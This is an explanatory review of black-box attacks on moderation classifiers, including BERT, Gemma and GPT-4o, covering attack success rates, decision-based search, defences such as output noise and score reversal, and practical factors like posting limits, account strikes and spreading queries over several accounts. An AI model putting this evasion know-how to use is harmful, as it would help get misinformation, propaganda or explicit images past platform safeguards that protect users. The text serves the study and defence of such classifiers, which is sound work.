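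The next table shows BERT-ATTACK's results in these targeted tests, with the average number of queries in brackets. The researchers trained BiLSTM, a small neural network with about a million parameters, from scratch. BERT and Google's two Gemma models, which have 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, had already learned from large amounts of text before the researchers trained them for the tasks.

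| Prohibited texts | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News articles | 96% (565) | 95% (754) | 95% (762) | 55% (2,313) |
| Propaganda sentences | 94% (50) | 79% (100) | 85% (94) | 78% (110) |
| False claims | 85% (123) | 62% (207) | 76% (254) | 80% (174) |
| Rumour threads | 95% (131) | 69% (366) | 93% (259) | 100% (202) |

The two Gemma models are larger than BERT and were generally more accurate, but they were not reliably more robust. Przybyła and colleagues compared the victim models by the BODEGA score of the most successful attack on each. The largest model was by far the hardest to fool on news articles, but BERT was the most robust of the three pretrained models on every other task, including false claims and rumours. The gap was widest for false claims, where the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT.

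Some of the other gaps are small. On propaganda, the best scores were 0.50 against BERT and 0.53 against Gemma 7B, and there were only about 120 propaganda sentences to attack, so the order could easily be due to chance. The models also differed in training as well as size. To save computing power, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the Gemma models, while they trained BERT in the usual way. They don't explain the pattern, and all four attacked models date from 2024 or earlier.

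In the full results, the largest model, Gemma 7B, was the hardest to fool with DeepWordBug on all four tasks. DeepWordBug, which alters spelling, got 64% of false claims past BiLSTM, 27% past BERT and 3% past Gemma 7B. This is probably because Gemma 7B's far larger training set contained more misspellings. Its size gave much less protection against BERT-ATTACK, which mostly substitutes ordinary words.

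Training a classifier on adversarial examples may help more than making it larger. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams attacked BODEGA's tasks and a new one on COVID-19 misinformation. One of the three victim classifiers was trained on examples that BERT-ATTACK produced. On propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK changed 70% of the decisions of a BERT without this training, but only 32% of the specially trained model's. Two of the teams lost about as much, with Palöri's success rate falling from 97% to 54% and TurQUaz's from 68% to 26%. The two leading teams lost very little. OpenFact still changed 93% of the decisions, down from 97%, and TextTrojaners 97%, down from 99%, although TextTrojaners needed an average of 10,287 queries per sentence, up from 4,097. The training may not explain all of these differences,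 because the specially trained model was a RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

### Whether the meaning survives

All these success rates depend on the altered text keeping its meaning, which a BODEGA score only estimates. Przybyła and colleagues checked by hand the 20 examples with the highest BODEGA scores in each of the four tasks, all from BERT-ATTACK against BiLSTM, and judged that 82.5% had kept their meaning. This figure is probably generous, since these were the highest-scoring examples from attacks on the most vulnerable classifier.

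All 20 propaganda examples kept their meaning, but one news article, five fact-checking examples and eight rumour threads did not. In one fact-checking example, BERT-ATTACK changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987. The text looks almost identical after this one-character edit, but a true claim has become false, so a classifier that changes its decision may be right to do so.

A later check used a fairer sample and gave a much wider range of results. After the 2024 contest, annotators read 100 randomly chosen successful attacks from each team, all against the specially trained model in the fact-checking task. The two teams with the highest average BODEGA scores, OpenFact and TextTrojaners, had preserved the meaning in only 11% and 7% of their examples. SINAI, which came last in the automatic ranking, had preserved it in 99%. SINAI replaced characters with lookalikes, while OpenFact often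 changed names, dates and places. OpenFact's successful attacks still had an average BLEURT semantic score of 0.82 in this task, so the score failed to reflect most of the changes in meaning.

Multiplying each team's share of changed decisions by the share that kept their meaning changes the ranking again. OpenFact changed every decision in this test, but only about 11% of its texts would have succeeded with the meaning intact. SINAI changed half the decisions, which gives about 50%. The highest estimate is about 65%, for MMU_NLP, which finished fifth of six and used about 200 queries per text. These figures are rough because the first two annotators of each example disagreed fairly often and fact checking is unusually sensitive to small edits.

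Look-alike characters also have weaknesses that the annotators' judgements don't capture. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues point out that readers may distrust a post with oddly shaped letters. A platform could also convert the letters to their standard forms before classifying the post, and the attacker would then have to find different words.

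## Searching when the score is blurred or withheld

A platform can withhold the confidence score and show only the decision, or it can round or distort the score. Either way, an attacker learns less from each query. The difference depends on how far the post is from the threshold, so decision-based attacks search where the decision is hardest to predict.

### How much each query reveals

Information theory measures an answer in bits. One bit is the information in a yes or no when both are equally likely. For an answer with several possible values, the average information is

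*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the attacker gives to the *i*-th value before asking. A score with two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A decision carries at most 1 bit.

Both figures are maximums. A small edit rarely changes the score much, and if the attacker expects one of five equally likely values, the score provides 2.3 bits. The decision can fall much further below its maximum. If the platform accepts only one variant in a hundred, each decision provides about 0.08 bits, because the attacker already expected a rejection.

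Suppose the film site lowers its threshold to 0.5, and a user posts "The nurse secretly poisoned the old count." The classifier scores it 0.95. Replacing "nurse" with "carer" lowers the score to 0.91, replacing "old" with "elderly" leaves it at 0.95, and replacing "poisoned" with "finished off" lowers it to 0.72. The site removes all three variants, so the user can't tell that "finished off" brought the post much closer to the threshold.

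The same arithmetic explains the earlier example in which only one of 1,000 combinations of substitutes got a post accepted. Identifying that combination takes about 10 bits, so ten decisions would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining combinations. But the platform will almost certainly remove the first post, so that decision provides only about 0.01 bits, and the attacker needs about 500 attempts on average.

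### Working back from an accepted version

A decision-based attack starts with a heavily altered version that the platform accepts. The attacker then moves back towards the original and undoes any step that leads to a removal. Here the user of the film site first replaces five words at once, then restores them one at a time.

| Query | Text | Decision |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The carer quietly finished off the elderly nobleman. | Accepted |
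| 2 | The nurse quietly finished off the elderly nobleman. | Accepted |
| 3 | The nurse secretly finished off the elderly nobleman. | Accepted |
| 4 | The nurse secretly poisoned the elderly nobleman. | Removed |
| 5 | The nurse secretly finished off the old nobleman. | Accepted |
| 6 | The nurse secretly finished off the old count. | Removed |

The user keeps the version from query 5, which differs from the original in two places. These decisions are more informative than the three removals because the text is now close enough to the threshold that either outcome is plausible. The attacker needs an accepted version to start from, and finding one that still gives away the ending can take more queries.

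With images, the attacker can blend the original with an accepted picture and repeatedly halve the range of blends in which the decision changes. Ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, then takes small random steps along the decision boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while it is still accepted.

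HopSkipJump, a 2020 method by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, chooses its direction more carefully. At the boundary, it adds *n* random patterns *uᵢ* to the image, one at a time, and estimates the direction that leads further into the accepted region:

*g* ≈ (1 / *n*) Σ *φᵢuᵢ*

Here *φᵢ* is +1 if the classifier accepts the image with that pattern and −1 if it doesn't. Score-based attacks also use random patterns to estimate a direction, but they use the difference in scores where this attack uses a plus or minus sign. The attack steps in the estimated direction, returns to the boundary and repeats. Far from the boundary every sign would be the same, and the average would give no useful direction.

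An attacker who sees a score doesn't always do better than one who sees only the label. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label within 100,000 queries. Two of them, including an adapted Square Attack, could see the confidence of the classifier's top label. SignFlip, which used only the label, beat both over most of the query range. But the top label's confidence gives no direct information about the wanted label until that label becomes the top one, whereas either score from a two-label moderation classifier reveals the other.

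### Text attacks with few queries

Researchers who work on text usually call decision-based attacks "hard-label" attacks. Most of these methods replace words at random until the decision changes, then improve the result one word at a time. In the example, such a method would settle on "finished off" without checking whether another verb would have let it restore "count".

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can revisit earlier choices. After the random start, LBA picks one of the altered positions, proposes another synonym and assesses the new text before sending it to the classifier. The assessment multiplies two estimates. The first is how often changes at that position have coincided with a changed decision so far, which replaces the word ranking that a score-based attack gets from the scores. The second is the quality of the text, which combines similarity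 to the original, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. LBA usually discards unpromising candidates without querying the classifier, but occasionally sends one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Guo and colleagues tested LBA, four older hard-label attacks and two score-based attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, with the same query budgets on 500 texts from each of four collections. The table shows the share of attacks that changed a BERT classifier's decision.

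| Texts | Average words | Query budget | TextBugger (score) | TextFooler (score) | Hard-label attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 50 | 32.6% | 13.7% | 90.7% |
| | | 150 | 63.3% | 73.2% | 94.6% |
| News items | 43 | 100 | 23.9% | 16.1% | 78.0% |
| | | 300 | 56.8% | 55.9% | 87.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 200 | 38.4% | 32.2% | 97.1% |
| | | 600 | 76.4% | 80.1% | 99.6% |
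| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 400 | 44.8% | 40.3% | 87.3% |
| | | 1,000 | 76.1% | 75.0% | 93.3% |

The attacks that ignored the score succeeded more often at every budget. Guo and colleagues give a single success rate for all the hard-label attacks, presumably because these attacks share the random first stage and differ only in how they improve the text afterwards. The score-based attacks start by ranking words, using about one query per word. For an average Yelp review, this takes about 150 of the 200 queries.

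Having the score doesn't disadvantage an attacker, who can still run LBA. But hiding it is weak protection against an attacker who can send even 50 variants and see the decision on each immediately.

The later stages matter because the random start damages the text. With 50 queries on short film reviews, the oldest hard-label method, HLA, changed 31% of the words and LBA changed 14%. TextFooler changed 11%, but only in the few reviews where it succeeded, which were probably the easiest to attack. At the largest budgets, LBA changed fewer words than TextFooler on all four collections and succeeded more often.

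Ten volunteers then judged whether 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two collections were positive or negative. Their judgements matched the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the short reviews, where guessing would give about 50%. A short review has few words that can be changed without affecting its meaning, so many of the successes on short texts probably changed or obscured the meaning, and the same would apply to a one-line post.

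The attacks also worked on language models, though less reliably on the strongest one tested. With the smallest budgets, they changed a GPT-4o model's decision on 72% of the short reviews and 51% of the Yelp reviews, and LBA had to replace about a fifth of the words. The classifiers sorted reviews and news rather than prohibited posts, and the experiment counted label changes in any direction.

### Rounding and severity levels

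Platforms and services that return a score can make it coarser. Rounding to one decimal leaves 11 possible values, or at most 3.5 bits, and four severity levels carry at most 2 bits. Some commercial moderation services return severity levels like these.

Rounding hides changes smaller than its step, so it should hinder attacks on images, which compare tiny differences in the score. It does much less against attacks on text, because one substitution can move the score by several hundredths. With four equal severity levels, the film site would return the top level for both 0.95 and 0.91, but "finished off", at 0.72, would drop the post to the level below. The attacker can then use the border at 0.75 as an intermediate target on the way to the threshold at 0.5.

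*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) found rounding even less useful on images than this reasoning suggests. Reducing the outputs from 32 bits to 8, 4 or 2 bits left the success rates of ZOO and a related attack unchanged. The 2-bit result is surprising because 2 bits allow only four values, which should erase nearly all the small differences that ZOO measures. The result may depend on how the researchers rounded the outputs.

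Coarse scores also make the classifier less useful to honest users. If a moderation service returns only four levels, a forum that buys it can't set its threshold at 0.85, and the forum's moderators can't sort a long queue by score to read the worst posts first.

### Added noise

Adding random noise to a classifier's scores makes the same post score slightly differently each time. According to *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough to stop ZOO and a similar attack on standard image datasets without affecting the classifier's accuracy.

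Such faint noise works because the attacks depend on even smaller differences between scores. In the earlier illustration of ZOO, raising and lowering one number in an image produced scores that differed by 0.0004. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each score hides that difference. The attacker can repeat the queries and average the scores, but even reducing the noise to the size of the difference would take about 1,250 repetitions of each query for just one of the image's 150,528 numbers.

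Averaging works in easier conditions. The same 2019 study found that an attacker with white-box access could overcome the noise by averaging a few outputs, and *Output Randomization* (2021) reports the same with 10 to 100 samples. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* claims that its noise withstood repeated queries from black-box attackers. These findings are compatible, because the number of repetitions needed depends on how small a difference the attacker has to detect.

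Changing a word usually shifts the score much more than changing a pixel. Replacing "nurse" with "carer" lowered the spoiler score by 0.04, which an attacker could usually detect through noise of 0.01 without repeating a query. Hiding that shift would take several times as much noise, and honest users would notice. Even noise of 0.01 causes mistakes near a threshold. If a customer of a moderation service removes posts that score above 0.5, a post with a true score of 0.505 would stay up about three times in ten.

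Stronger noise can also change the classifier's decisions. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence on an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, and the Square Attack still succeeded on 83.5% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 99.5% without the defence.

### Scores that mislead the search

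Instead of hiding the useful difference, a platform can reverse it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence known as AAA, which changes the scores after the classifier has made its decision. AAA works on the margin, the gap between the classifier's two strongest labels before it converts its raw outputs into confidence scores. It divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the order within each one. In the simplest version, with intervals of length 6, the first interval follows the rule

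margin shown = 6 − true margin.

As the attacker gets closer to changing the decision, the displayed margin grows, so a search that keeps only improvements turns back. The decision itself stays the same. Applied to the film site's two-label classifier, the rule would give these results:

| True spoiler score | Decision | Score shown |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.95 | Removed | 0.955 |
| 0.90 | Removed | 0.978 |
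| 0.70 | Removed | 0.994 |
| 0.55 | Removed | 0.997 |
| 0.45 | Accepted | 0.003 |

An honest user would be badly misled about a borderline post. Chen, Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by also adjusting the top label's confidence towards an accurate value. They tested the defence on image classifiers with 10 and 1,000 labels. In those classifiers, the confidence depends on all the labels and the margin on only two, so the defence can adjust one without changing the other. With two labels, the margin determines the confidence, so the platform has to choose between misleading the attacker and giving users an accurate score. Shorter intervals would limit the distortion but also weaken the defence.

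After a Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries per image, the undefended 10-label classifier labelled 0.09% of the images correctly, compared with 80.6% with AAA. AAA kept accuracy on unaltered images at about 95% and made the confidence scores slightly more accurate. Training the classifier on adversarial examples instead gave 67.4% accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87%.

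An attacker who knows about AAA can search in the opposite direction. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that this reduced the share of correctly labelled images from 81% to 57% within 100 queries. They therefore proposed a second version, which follows a sine curve and reverses only part of each interval. It lost almost no protection in the same test. They also argued that real attackers would need many queries and much effort to discover which defence they faced.

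Two later studies defeated the sine version by letting the attack reverse direction. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, let the attacker switch between lowering and raising the score whenever progress stopped, and report that success rates rose by more than 35%. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested a similar reversal on several defences. The table shows the share of images that one ImageNet classifier still labelled correctly after a Square Attack of up to 2,500 queries. The last column gives the worst result from four versions of the attack.

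| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Attack with reversals | Worst of four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Noise added to the image | 97.7% | 49.8% | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| AAA, sine version | 100% | 61.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| AAA, simple version | 100% | 79.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

The simple version of AAA was the best defence against the standard attack, but only an undefended model did worse against an attacker who reversed direction. The Dashed Line Defense, designed by Fu and colleagues, cuts each interval into narrow strips. The displayed margin moves with the true one in every other strip and against it in the rest, so an attacker can't rely on either direction for long. Fu and colleagues chose the attacks in this comparison, and AAA also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

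Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying the raw outputs by a random number for each query instead. In one version the number ranges from 0.5 to 10, so a post with a true score of 0.95 could receive any score from 0.81 to almost exactly 1. The score never crosses 0.5, but a customer with a threshold of 0.9 would sometimes remove the post and sometimes leave it up. Claims that these defences preserve accuracy apply only to the classifier's top label, and much of moderation depends on thresholds other than 0.5.

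Javeri and colleagues designed a defence that calculates which false scores would steer the attacker furthest from the right direction. They tested it, AAA and random scaling against two attacks adapted to such defences. The more successful attack fooled the classifier on 30% of images with the new defence, 36% with random scaling and 41% with AAA. The advantage is smaller than it appears, because the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 34% of images against the new defence, apparently under the same noise limit. The new defence also distorted the outputs about twice as much as AAA on average and made the classifier about 15% slower.

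These misleading scores don't hinder an attacker who ignores them and uses only the classifier's decisions. Three of the studies acknowledge this, and Chen, Huang and colleagues consider decision-based attacks too inefficient to be a serious threat because, they say, such attacks need thousands of queries on images. Guo and colleagues' results make that argument less convincing for text. A false score can waste an attacker's queries, but a defence that leaves every decision unchanged can't protect a classifier better than hiding the score would.

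### Attributing a platform's response to its classifier

In all these experiments, the classifier responds to every query immediately. An attacker on a social network has to infer the classifier's decision from what happens to a post, which also depends on other parts of the moderation system.

Delayed responses slow the search because the attacker needs each one before choosing the next variant. If each response took a day, 50 queries would take 50 days. A post that is still up after a day may also be waiting for review, so the attacker can never be certain that the platform has accepted it. Posting many variants at once would save time, but the attacker couldn't use one response to choose the next variant, and the batch would be easier to notice.

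Human reviewers and user reports can make a wording that passed the classifier look like a failure. If a rewording lowers a post's score enough to avoid automatic removal, but someone reports the post and a moderator takes it down, the attacker may discard that wording. A moderator who understands the hidden message may remove every version of it, so the attacker can't tell from the removals which wording the classifier would pass. A failed wording can also look successful if a moderator wrongly approves a post that the classifier had flagged for review.

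Even occasional errors of this kind remove much of the information in a decision. If one response in ten is wrong at random, a decision that would have carried 1 bit of information carries only 0.53 bits, and if one in four is wrong, it carries 0.19. An attacker in a laboratory could repeat the query and take the majority answer. On a platform that matches new uploads against removed posts, repeating the query may only trigger the match, and even a reworded copy may be rejected for resembling the earlier post rather than for its own score.

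A user who doesn't receive or notice an explanation can mistake demotion for acceptance, although EU law requires platforms to inform users of demotions. Low views on a single post are weak evidence of demotion, because views also depend on the time of day, the topic and chance.

Finally, the platform can retrain the classifier or move the threshold during the search. This particularly affects decision-based attacks, which are designed to finish close to the boundary. A variant that scores 0.49 when the threshold is 0.5 stops working if the platform lowers the threshold to 0.45. The attacker sees that the variant was removed but can't tell whether the wording, the threshold or the classifier was responsible.

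Some notices reduce this uncertainty. If a platform in the EU notifies a user that an automated system detected the post and decided to remove it, a human reviewer probably did not make the decision, although the notice may not distinguish a classifier from a match with an earlier post. The attacker receives no comparable notice when a post is accepted, and decision-based attacks build on those acceptances.

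## How many queries an attacker can make and what they cost

The text attacks described so far used from a dozen to more than 10,000 queries on a single text. On a platform, each query is a post from an account. Platforms limit how many posts an account can make, and they penalize accounts whose posts break the rules. The posting limit determines how long an attack takes, but the penalties are likely to stop it long before it finishes.

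### Posting limits

X allows an unverified account 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, and divides the daily allowance into half-hourly limits. The limit was 2,400 posts a day until at least April 2026, according to Social Media Today, which interprets the cut as a measure against bots and spam. A subscription may lift the new limit, but X gives no separate figure for paying accounts, and another paragraph of its help page still mentions 2,400. The cheapest subscription costs $3 a month, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*.

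Other networks set very different limits. An account on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, can create 1,666 records, such as posts, likes and follows, an hour and 11,666 a day, according to Bluesky's *Rate limits*. Bluesky wanted limits "high enough to affect no human users" that would still hold back spam bots. An account that publishes through Instagram's API can make 100 posts in 24 hours, according to Meta's *Instagram Platform*.

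In the BODEGA benchmark, which did not limit queries, BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 76 queries for a sentence and 910 for a news article. The table shows how long one account, posting at a steady pace, would take to make that many posts.

| Limit | Posts a day | Sentence (76 queries) | News article (910 queries) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X, original posts only | 50 | 1.5 days | 18 days |
| Instagram, through the API | 100 | 18 hours | 9 days |
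| X, posts and replies | 250 | 7 hours | 3.6 days |
| X, before the cut | 2,400 | 46 minutes | 9 hours |
| Bluesky | 11,666 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

The most demanding attack in the 2024 contest used 10,287 queries per sentence. Attacking one sentence this way would take nearly seven months using original posts on X and about six hours on Bluesky. All these times assume that the platform responds at once and does nothing about an account that posts hundreds of versions of the same text.

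In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) estimated that social media platforms accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. They wrote that platforms don't disclose their limits, and based their estimate on the help pages of two companies that make tools for scheduling posts. But X did publish a limit at the time, and it was 2,400 posts a day, far above their range. X has since cut its limit, and the estimate now fits the limit for original posts well.

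### An attack designed for 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues allowed the attacker 50 queries per text in most of their experiments, and they designed an attack, TREPAT, for that limit. TREPAT skips BERT-ATTACK's word ranking and gets candidate wordings from a language model that the attacker runs, so generating them uses no queries.

TREPAT divides the text into fragments of about a sentence or a long phrase and asks the language model for five rephrasings of each. A complete rephrasing usually changes more than necessary, so TREPAT compares it with the original and separates it into small edits. In the paper's example, the model rewrote a sentence about food prices with three edits: "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". The attacker can use these edits alone or in any combination, so one rephrasing gives seven variants to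 test.

TREPAT chooses among the variants using beam search. It tests variants with a single edit, keeps the five that lower the score most, adds another edit to each and repeats until the decision changes. If it runs out of edits, the language model rephrases the best variant so far. The researchers also tested a simple version of TREPAT that sends the complete rephrasings without splitting them into edits.

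The attack doesn't need a powerful language model. Przybyła and colleagues compared six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The smallest had the best results on two of the four tasks, and the differences between models were small. For the main tests they chose OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of a BERT classifier's decisions that each attack changed within 50 queries. BeamAttack used 10,287 queries per sentence in the contest, but here it runs with the settings that use the fewest queries.

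| Texts | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK without ranking | BeamAttack | TREPAT, full | TREPAT, simple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 35% | 35% | 24% | 39% | 56% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 5% | 6% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 19% | 30% |

The limit had the greatest effect on long texts. With unlimited queries, BERT-ATTACK changed about 90% of decisions on news articles. With 50 queries, it changed none, because it used all 50 to rank words. A version that picked words at random changed 11%. Simple TREPAT did best, but it failed on 70% of the articles and 83% of the rumour threads. All these figures are for untargeted attacks.

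On short texts, simple TREPAT often succeeded by rewriting most of the post. Its successful propaganda examples differed from the originals in more than half of their characters, and their average BLEURT score for similarity of meaning was only 0.54. Simple TREPAT therefore came last on propaganda sentences by BODEGA score, which penalizes such changes, while full TREPAT and BERT-ATTACK tied for first. On news articles, simple TREPAT changed only about 2% of the characters, since rephrasing one fragment leaves the rest of a long article untouched.

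Two linguists compared 350 of TREPAT's successful examples with those of the strongest rival attack. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT had kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They found its language more natural in three of the four tasks, though by a small margin in two of them. Because the linguists chose the better of two versions, these percentages don't measure how many examples kept their meaning. In one original sentence, Sleipnir, a horse in Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-ATTACK changed this to six legs, and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number.

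Przybyła and colleagues also noticed that language models tend to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms that don't fit the text. TREPAT discards most of these suggestions. The problem would probably be worse with insults and threats than with the misinformation in these tests.

The researchers repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the BODEGA scores over all tasks and classifiers. Both versions of TREPAT scored clearly higher at the three lower limits. BeamAttack's more thorough search began to help only at 250 queries. An attacker restricted to original posts on X would need five days to make that many.

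TREPAT is limited to a realistic number of queries but assumes unrealistic access to the classifier. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that it uses a continuous score, such as "27% credible", whereas a user would typically learn only that the platform had rejected the post. They deliberately kept this requirement so that companies could test their own classifiers with TREPAT but attackers couldn't use it directly. This safeguard may be weaker for the simple version, which probably needs the score only to decide how to continue when the first rephrasings fail.

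The comparison also leaves out the hard-label attacks that Guo and colleagues tested, which succeeded on most short film reviews within the same budget. The two sets of results come from different texts, so they don't show which attack is better.

A query budget for each text also doesn't account for what an attacker learns from earlier texts. Przybyła and colleagues describe an earlier system, XARELLO, that attacks the same classifier many times and learns which changes tend to work. It then needs far fewer queries for a new text, although this may not hold if the platform updates its classifier often. This approach is more useful to a spammer, who could spread the queries used for learning over thousands of similar messages, than to someone with a single post to publish.

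### Rejected posts and accepted posts

Facebook records a strike against an account for a violation, and these strikes can stop an attacker long before limits on the number of posts do. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike usually brings a warning, and the next five restrict features such as posting in groups. The seventh brings a one-day ban on posting, the eighth a three-day ban and the ninth a seven-day ban. Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, describes harsher penalties. After five strikes, the user may receive further 30-day bans or lose the account, and Meta may disable an account over a single post for the most serious violations, such as child sexual exploitation. The two pages are hard to reconcile, so an attacker can't be sure how many strikes an account will survive.

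In the earlier example, an attacker reworded "The butler finally confesses to the theft", and the film site removed seven of the nine posts. Seven strikes on Facebook would bring a one-day ban. In a search of 910 queries that starts from a prohibited article, the platform might remove nearly every post. If each removal counted as a strike and the attacker abandoned an account after seven, the search would use up about 130 accounts. If X's posting limit were the only constraint, one account could finish the search in 18 days.

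Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count rejected queries separately. They calculate the cost of an attack as

cost = *Qc₀* + *Q*ᵣ*c*ᵣ

where *Q* is the number of all queries, *c₀* is the small cost of making any query, *Q*ᵣ is the number of rejected queries and *c*ᵣ is the additional cost of each rejection. Earlier studies had counted only *Q*.

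One study tested several decision-based attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the image's original label as the prohibited category. At least half of each attack's queries led to a rejection. The Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries, 84% of which were rejected, and HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752, 54% of which were rejected. Attacks that search along the decision boundary can be expected to have such high rejection rates.

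Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of rejections with an idea from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with plenty of eggs can start halfway up and keep halving the range, but someone with only one has to start at the bottom and try every floor in turn. An attacker can likewise start from an accepted version of an image and move towards the original in small steps until the classifier rejects one. With 1,000 possible steps, the choices are roughly as follows.

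| Search | Queries | Rejections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halve the range each time | 10 | About 5 |
| Take one step at a time | Up to 1,000 | 1 |
| Take large steps, then small ones | Up to about 64 | 2 |

Building this kind of search into existing attacks reduced rejections by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The new version of RayS, an attack that changes rectangular areas of an image, had less than half as many rejections and made only two to three times as many queries. HopSkipJump's new version reduced rejections by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, and the number of accepted queries rose at least 350-fold.

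Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. Both versions of the attack left visible noise in the images but preserved their explicit content. The original version needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The new one needed 311, of which it flagged 79. The detector's owner doesn't penalize customers for submitting such images, so the researchers estimated how many accounts each attack would use up on a platform that restricts accounts after seven violations, as Facebook does. They estimated 25 for the original attack and 12 for the new one.

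Whether an attacker should make more accepted posts to avoid a few rejections depends on how many of each an account can make. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and X's published rules, including X's old limit of 2,400 posts a day, that a single account could make at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many accepted queries as rejected ones. At 50 original posts a day, an account that lasts four days can make only 200 posts. If it survives ten rejections, the ratio is about 20 to 1, so replacing a few rejections with hundreds of accepted posts no longer makes sense.

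Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, had already objected that accepted queries also use up an attacker's resources. They calculated that the modified HopSkipJump makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 rejected ones. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, 100 rejections use up ten accounts. But if the attacker also has to open a new account after every 2,400 posts, the million accepted posts use up about 400 accounts, or 20,000 if the limit is 50 posts per account.

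Salmani and colleagues therefore adapt the search to the ratio between the cost of a rejection and the cost of an acceptance. If a rejection costs nine times as much, their method tests the point a tenth of the way from the accepted image to the original, rather than the halfway point. The classifier will probably accept that point, and if it doesn't, the attacker has narrowed the search to a tenth of the range. When the costs are equal, the method halves the range as usual. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, always halving the range costs about 2.5 times as much as their method.

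They also changed how attacks such as HopSkipJump estimate a direction. The modified attacks add random patterns to an image slightly inside the accepted region, rather than exactly on the boundary, so that fewer patterns cause a rejection. They give those rejections more weight in the average. When rejections cost at least 100 times as much as acceptances, this change alone reduced the remaining noise by about 40% for the same total cost. When rejections cost only two to five times as much, the improvements were small.

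Neither team tested text, where such fine steps don't exist because the attacker changes whole words, and a sentence contains only a few. An image attacker needs to keep refining after the first acceptance to reduce visible noise, but someone who wants to publish a post may have no reason to continue. In the example with the poisoned count, the film site accepted the attacker's first version, which already gave away the ending. The other five queries only brought the wording closer to the original and led to two removals.

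### Using more accounts

Posting limits and strikes apply to accounts, so an attacker with more accounts can make more queries. Ten accounts with 50 posts a day each would shorten BERT-ATTACK's 18 days to less than two. The ranking stage is easy to divide among accounts, because the attacker can remove a different word in each post without waiting for earlier results. Choosing the replacements is harder to divide, since each choice depends on the results of earlier ones.

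Results from different accounts may be hard to compare, because Facebook's response to a post depends partly on the account's history. Meta also tries to disable accounts that users create to get around its restrictions.

Debenedetti and colleagues assume that setting up accounts is the attacker's main expense and mention that people can buy them, but neither they nor Salmani and colleagues give a price. If an account costs *p*, the better attack on the commercial detector would cost 12*p* per image instead of 25*p*. A spammer who expects the image to reach thousands of people might pay either price, but an ordinary user probably wouldn't.

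On X, paying for a subscription might be easier than opening more accounts. If it restored the old limit, $3 a month would allow as many posts a day as 48 free accounts. It presumably wouldn't help an attacker whose posts keep breaking the rules, because a suspension ends paid accounts too.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

A classifier that examines each post separately can't detect that an account has just sent 40 versions of the same sentence. A stateful detector can, because it stores earlier queries and compares each new one with them. If several are unusually similar, the platform can treat them as an attack and block the account, even if the classifier accepted every post. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two such defences for machine-learning models, one proposed by Chen, Carlini and Wagner in 2020 and Blacklight, from 2022.

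The attacks that avoid rejections may be easier for such a detector to notice, because they make more queries and many of these differ from the previous one by a tiny step. Debenedetti and colleagues don't include stateful detection in their measure of cost. They wanted to evade a more basic defence, banning users after many rejected queries, which they expect almost any security system to have.

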